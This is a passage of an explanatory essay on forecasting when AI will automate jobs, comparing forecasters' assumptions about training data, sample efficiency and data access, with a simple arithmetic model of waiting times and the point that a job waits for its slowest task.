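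AI mastered persuasion early even though it is hard to check automatically. This may be because an unpersuasive sentence does no harm, because humans evolved language recently, or because the training data contains many related conversations. No test so far distinguishes between these explanations. Removing dialogue from a model's training data would test the last one.

To compare the explanations properly, a researcher would have to draw a random sample of O*NET tasks, rate them on each property before testing any models, and then wait to see the order in which AI masters them.

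Until someone does that, the scarcity rule seems to have little predictive power left for broad kinds of work. It separates physical jobs from desk jobs, but so does Moravec's paradox, and within desk work it mispredicts persuasion, prose and research judgement unless someone adjusts it. It is more useful for comparing tasks that are alike in other ways. If two jobs use the same robot hand and have the same tolerance for mistakes, AI will probably master the one with more varied video first.

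## What does this mean for forecasts of when jobs are automated?

Knowing which of two similar jobs AI will master first isn't enough to predict when it will master either. Published forecasts differ by decades, and much of the disagreement is about how much data AI will need to learn a job and whether the people who own that data will share it.

### What forecasters assume about data

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, gave some of the earliest dates on Patel's podcast in 2025. Douglas thought AI that could step into an office job much as a new employee does was "very likely" by 2027 and almost certain by 2030, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans*. He said existing algorithms were enough "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data". Bricken agreed, and thought this would hold even if developers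 had to teach the model every task by hand, because the data is fairly easy to collect and the salaries at stake are so large.

Douglas explained robots' slow progress in the same way. Nobody has a store of recorded human movement comparable to the code on GitHub. He expected AI to do office work and people to do physical work for about a decade. This is close to the scarcity rule, with dates added. The 2027 date looks early because the best agents still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But their scores have risen quickly, so 2030 is still plausible.

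Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubted that collecting data could get AI that far. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replied that it wouldn't be worth building a training programme for the way one lab prepares its slides, then another for the lab's next small task, and that people are valuable because they pick up such things as they go. He expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as a person. He put artificial general intelligence (AGI) a decade or two away, defining it as AI that could automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

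By June 2026 he had become a little more optimistic about training AI on specific tasks. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* he accepts that companies can train models on the common tasks of an accountant or analyst. This training takes far more examples than a person would need, but the company can use the trained model in billions of sessions. He would still bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. That bet is about employment, so he could win it even if AI wrote nearly all the code.

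Reed gives no date for the automation of most jobs. He expects AI to become good at each kind of work only after companies have used it for that work and collected data from the results. He thinks AI companies may take over industries one at a time, perhaps by running the businesses themselves. He still thinks the world almost certainly won't look normal in 50 years.

Forethought expects much faster progress once AI can do AI research. It guesses that AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve their own software very quickly inside a data centre. Forethought doesn't say when the explosion will happen.

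Forethought thinks missing data could delay the start of the explosion. There is plenty of code to learn from but much less data that shows good research judgement, so AI companies may have to record their researchers' screens. The explosion would then make some existing data obsolete, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it, but no such material would exist for a technique that AI invented last week. Still, Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

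The shortage of data on research judgement may matter less than Forethought feared. In the TasteVal experiments, published a month later, a model chose experiments more efficiently than the best human attempts, although those problems had clear scores.

### When might AI automate its own research?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates when AI will reach an early milestone it calls "Automated Coder." This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

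The AI Futures Project's next update explains how to calculate such a date from three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles the speed at which engineers at AI companies write software. He expects the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, to double every five months, and he thinks the milestone will come at a speed-up of about 20 times. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That points to the first half of 2028.

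Two other methods, based on the length of tasks AI can complete and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same few people guessed the inputs for all three. The dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. By November the group had moved its forecasts earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists its newest update under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

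The group's model treats data as improving in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guesses that modelling data separately would make the forecast dates slightly later, at least where synthetic data isn't good enough. But AI research may have a better supply of data than most work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) forecasts that AI companies will automate AI research before most other jobs, partly because they have unmatched data on their own work. Tentatively extrapolating recent trends, it estimates that AI could complete projects that take months by mid-2028.

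If AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone in mid-2028, the explosion takes a year, and Forethought's further year follows, AI would have learned most work in competitive industries by mid-2030. That is the earliest date these assumptions allow, since AI that can write all the software can't necessarily do all the research. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

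### Surveys and trends for office work

Broader surveys give much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, conducted in April and May, of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). Mertens and colleagues instead tested models on thousands of written tasks and extrapolated the trend in their results.

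| Forecast | Date | What should have happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 2030 | AI completes most written tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | The same |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2047 | Machines are better than people at every task |
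| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2116 | Full automation of labour |

The 2030 and 2050 dates can both be right because they use different standards. A minimally sufficient answer is one a manager would accept, which is a lower standard than mastery. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every office occupation, so its date depends on the last occupation to meet that standard. Its dates also assume that this happens before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the overall odds of it happening by 2050 are nearer 40% than 50%.

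Researchers' forecasts have changed a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a survey one year earlier put the dates in the last two rows at 2060 and 2164. The 69-year gap between those rows is also hard to explain, because jobs consist of tasks. The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of it.

Forecasters have also underestimated how soon AI would progress in well-recorded, checkable work. The World Economic Forum's *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017) reported on an earlier survey of 352 researchers, who expected AI to surpass people at translation by 2024 and at surgery by 2053, and placed high-level mathematics among the slower tasks. An Anthropic mathematician has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities have certified the proof, while AI has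 yet to surpass people at surgery. A forecaster who had ranked these tasks by available records, or by how easily software could check the results, would have placed mathematics earlier.

The 2026 panel was cautious about coding too. Its experts expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people about 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

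### Dates for physical work

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs score high, while nursing and general repair score low. Each year for the past 50 years, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do the year before. At that pace, halving the remaining quarter would take about 34 years.

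Recent gains on the robot benchmarks that Playground tracks suggest this forecast is too slow. But benchmarks usually test a robot in a few prepared settings, while a plumber works in a different kitchen every day.

Price is a separate obstacle to automation. Anthropic finds that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, and that if prices keep falling as they have, the share will take 40 years to reach 10%. This is a forecast of adoption rather than capability, since a robot can do a job well and still cost more than the person who does it now.

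Some estimates put the automation of physical work much later than that of cognitive work for reasons unrelated to training data. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents an illustrative economic model in which cognitive work becomes automatable after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The model assumes that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and that computing capacity grows by about 22% a year. If capacity doubled every year instead, the same formula would give about 3 and 27 years. The dates mostly follow from those assumptions, so they add little to a forecast.

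### A simple model of the wait

Some simple arithmetic shows why assumptions about data matter so much. Suppose AI masters a task once developers have collected as many hours of recordings as it needs. Let N be the hours needed today and C the hours collected each year. If neither changes, the wait is N/C years. With 10 million hours needed and 500,000 collected a year, AI masters the task in 20 years. (These are assumed numbers. About 240 people recording full time would produce 500,000 hours a year.)

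Now suppose that sample efficiency improves, so that the need halves every year. The wait t is the solution of

N/2^t = C × t

After two years, developers have collected 1 million hours and need 2.5 million. After three, they have 1.5 million and need 1.25 million. They reach the amount they need after about 2.8 years.

If collection also grows, starting at C = 500,000 hours a year and doubling every year, the total after t years is C × (2^t − 1)/ln 2 hours. The wait is then 3.9 years if sample efficiency doesn't improve and 2.1 years if the hours needed halve every year.

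The answer also depends on access to records. If only one firm will share its records, under an exclusive deal, and 30 people there do the task, they can record about 62,400 hours a year.

| Recordings collected | Need stays at 10 million hours | Need halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 hours a year | 20 years | 2.8 years |
| 500,000 hours a year, doubling yearly | 3.9 years | 2.1 years |
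| 62,400 hours a year, from one firm | 160 years | 5.0 years |
| None | Never | Never |

Douglas and Bricken rely on the second row, since they think companies can collect so much data that the need for it doesn't have to fall. Forethought relies on the last column and expects the need to fall by much more than half each year. Patel thinks the need will stay high for several years, and that much of an office job consists of small local tasks with few recordings each. Reed relies on the bottom row, arguing that if there is no data, no improvement in sample efficiency shortens the wait.

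The model counts every hour of film as equally useful, although varied film seems to teach robots more than repetitive film. It also leaves out practice and learning from related work, either of which can make recordings of the task itself unnecessary. The bottom row therefore applies only to jobs where an AI has no recordings, no realistic practice and nothing similar to learn from, and there are far fewer of these than jobs nobody has filmed.

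### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Patel thinks the sample efficiency of training has hardly improved over the last few years, and Forethought considers the record unclear. Forethought is more hopeful about in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its prompt without retraining. In-context learning already needs far fewer examples than training does, but it has weaknesses, and Forethought expects the biggest improvements only after AI has taken over AI research.

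The lessons AI companies buy for their models are another clue to how soon models will learn skills by themselves. Patel argues that companies wouldn't pay experts to teach models Excel if they expected a model that could soon learn it by itself. He also considers a good reply, that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Purchases of lessons in common software therefore show little. If companies were still paying for lessons in obscure software in 2030, that would be better evidence that models still couldn't learn by themselves.

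A more direct test would use software released after a model's training ended. Researchers could count how many examples each new model needs before it can use the software as well as an experienced person. If the number halved every year, dates like Forethought's would look much more reasonable. If it stayed the same while test scores rose, Patel would probably be right that companies are mostly adding data.

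Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, and he concludes that robots mainly lack a better way of learning. This supports the view that a few recordings could eventually be enough, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to finding that better way. It also applies only to tasks a person can do through the robot.

The evidence on private data mostly covers what companies do today, and most still refuse to let AI companies train on their records. Exclusive deals with hospitals, banks or law firms would be a reason to forecast earlier automation of their work. A few such deals may be enough for common jobs. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand less, and doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. If he is right, the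 spread through the economy that Reed expects to be slow could be fairly quick for common work, because AI would need access to only a small part of each industry to learn it.

Forethought says AI would have to learn skills specific to one role by shadowing the person who does the job, like an apprentice. Pooling data across firms wouldn't help much with these skills, so AI will probably take longer to learn them than the common ones, even if every firm cooperates.

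In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) describes a wider version of the same dispute. Those he calls "the alarmed" expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably within five to ten years. "The patient" expect it to take longer, partly because models don't yet learn well in context and still fail on unusual cases. A third camp, "the excited", thinks AI will create more work for people than it removes, a claim that can't be tested by counting recordings.

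### Why a job waits for its slowest task

AI hasn't mastered a job until it has mastered every core task, so the last task sets the date:

T(job) = the largest of T(task 1), T(task 2), …, T(task m)

Suppose a job has twenty core tasks. Developers can collect 500,000 hours of demonstrations a year on nineteen of them, but only the one firm's 62,400 on the last. If sample efficiency doesn't improve, AI masters the nineteen tasks in 20 years but the whole job in 160. The average wait across the twenty tasks is 27 years, which would be a badly misleading forecast for the job. If the hours needed halve every year, AI masters the nineteen tasks in 2.8 years and the whole job in 5.0.

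The same effect appears within a day's work. If a job involves twenty tasks a day and AI does each one acceptably 88% to 97% of the time, it will do all twenty acceptably on only 8% to 54% of days, assuming that failures are independent. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and fix them. A model could therefore reach the 2030 success rates that Mertens and colleagues project and still need someone to check its work.

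Forecasts about a share of someone's work are easy to confuse with forecasts about the whole job. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that more than half of Anthropic's staff think that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work. Only 5% of American workers think the same of their own work. Anthropic's staff know more about AI, and many of them do well-recorded work such as coding. But even if they are right, the remaining work may include the task that takes longest to automate.

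Employers can cut jobs before AI can do every task in them. In Tawil's example, four self-checkout kiosks and one employee who oversees them replace four cashiers, so three of the four jobs disappear even though nobody has automated the overseeing. Whether this happens elsewhere depends on demand. If software becomes much cheaper and customers want far more of it, companies may hire more engineers to do the part AI can't, as Patel expects. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* likewise suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

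Employment can also fall long after the technology is ready. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* quotes a forecaster who notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though their main task was effectively obsolete. The hub's forecasts mostly follow exposure rankings but diverge for teachers and warehouse workers, where forecasters also consider classroom norms and how quickly companies will install robots. Someone forecasting employment should therefore estimate when AI will master a job, then adjust for price, demand and what customers will accept.

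### How to use the scarcity rule in a forecast

The scarcity rule is most useful for adjusting an existing forecast for a similar, better-recorded task. Suppose a forecaster expects robots to master fitting taps by 2032, and suppose boiler repair would need 100 million new hours of film where fitting taps needs 10 million. In the simple model, the extra hours add 180 years if nothing improves, about 10 years if the need halves every five years, and only 2.4 years if it halves every year. If the need stays the same but developers double their collection every year, they add about 3 years.

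A shortage of recorded demonstrations delays automation by decades only if models keep needing as much data as they do now and nobody collects much more. Boiler repair probably won't stay short of data, because many people do it and filming them is cheap. A trade with a few dozen practitioners might, because nobody has much reason to pay for filming it. Work whose records belong to a few firms that refuse to share them might also stay short of data.

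The rule should change a forecast most for hands-on work in places that engineers can't rearrange, such as repairs in people's homes. It should also affect forecasts for long office tasks that depend on private files and that software can't easily check, such as difficult tax cases. It should hardly change a forecast for coding or mathematics, where a model can practise with automatic checking, or for short text conversations, which AI has handled well despite the shortage of professional recordings.

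For forecasts three to five years out, a forecaster can put a fair amount of weight on how many recordings of a job exist or are on order. Today's methods need a lot of data, and film that companies are collecting now will train the robots of 2028. Over ten years or more, how fast sample efficiency will improve is unknown and matters more than today's count of recordings, so a forecaster should mostly widen the range of dates for a poorly recorded job instead of making the central estimate decades later.

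When records exist but their owners won't share them, the automation date depends on whether the owners change their minds, so a forecaster can give a date for each case. For example, AI might master a hospital task in 2030 if hospitals license their recordings and in 2040 if they don't. If the forecaster gives licensing a 30% chance, the median estimate stays close to 2040 until the first large licensing deal, when it should move several years earlier.
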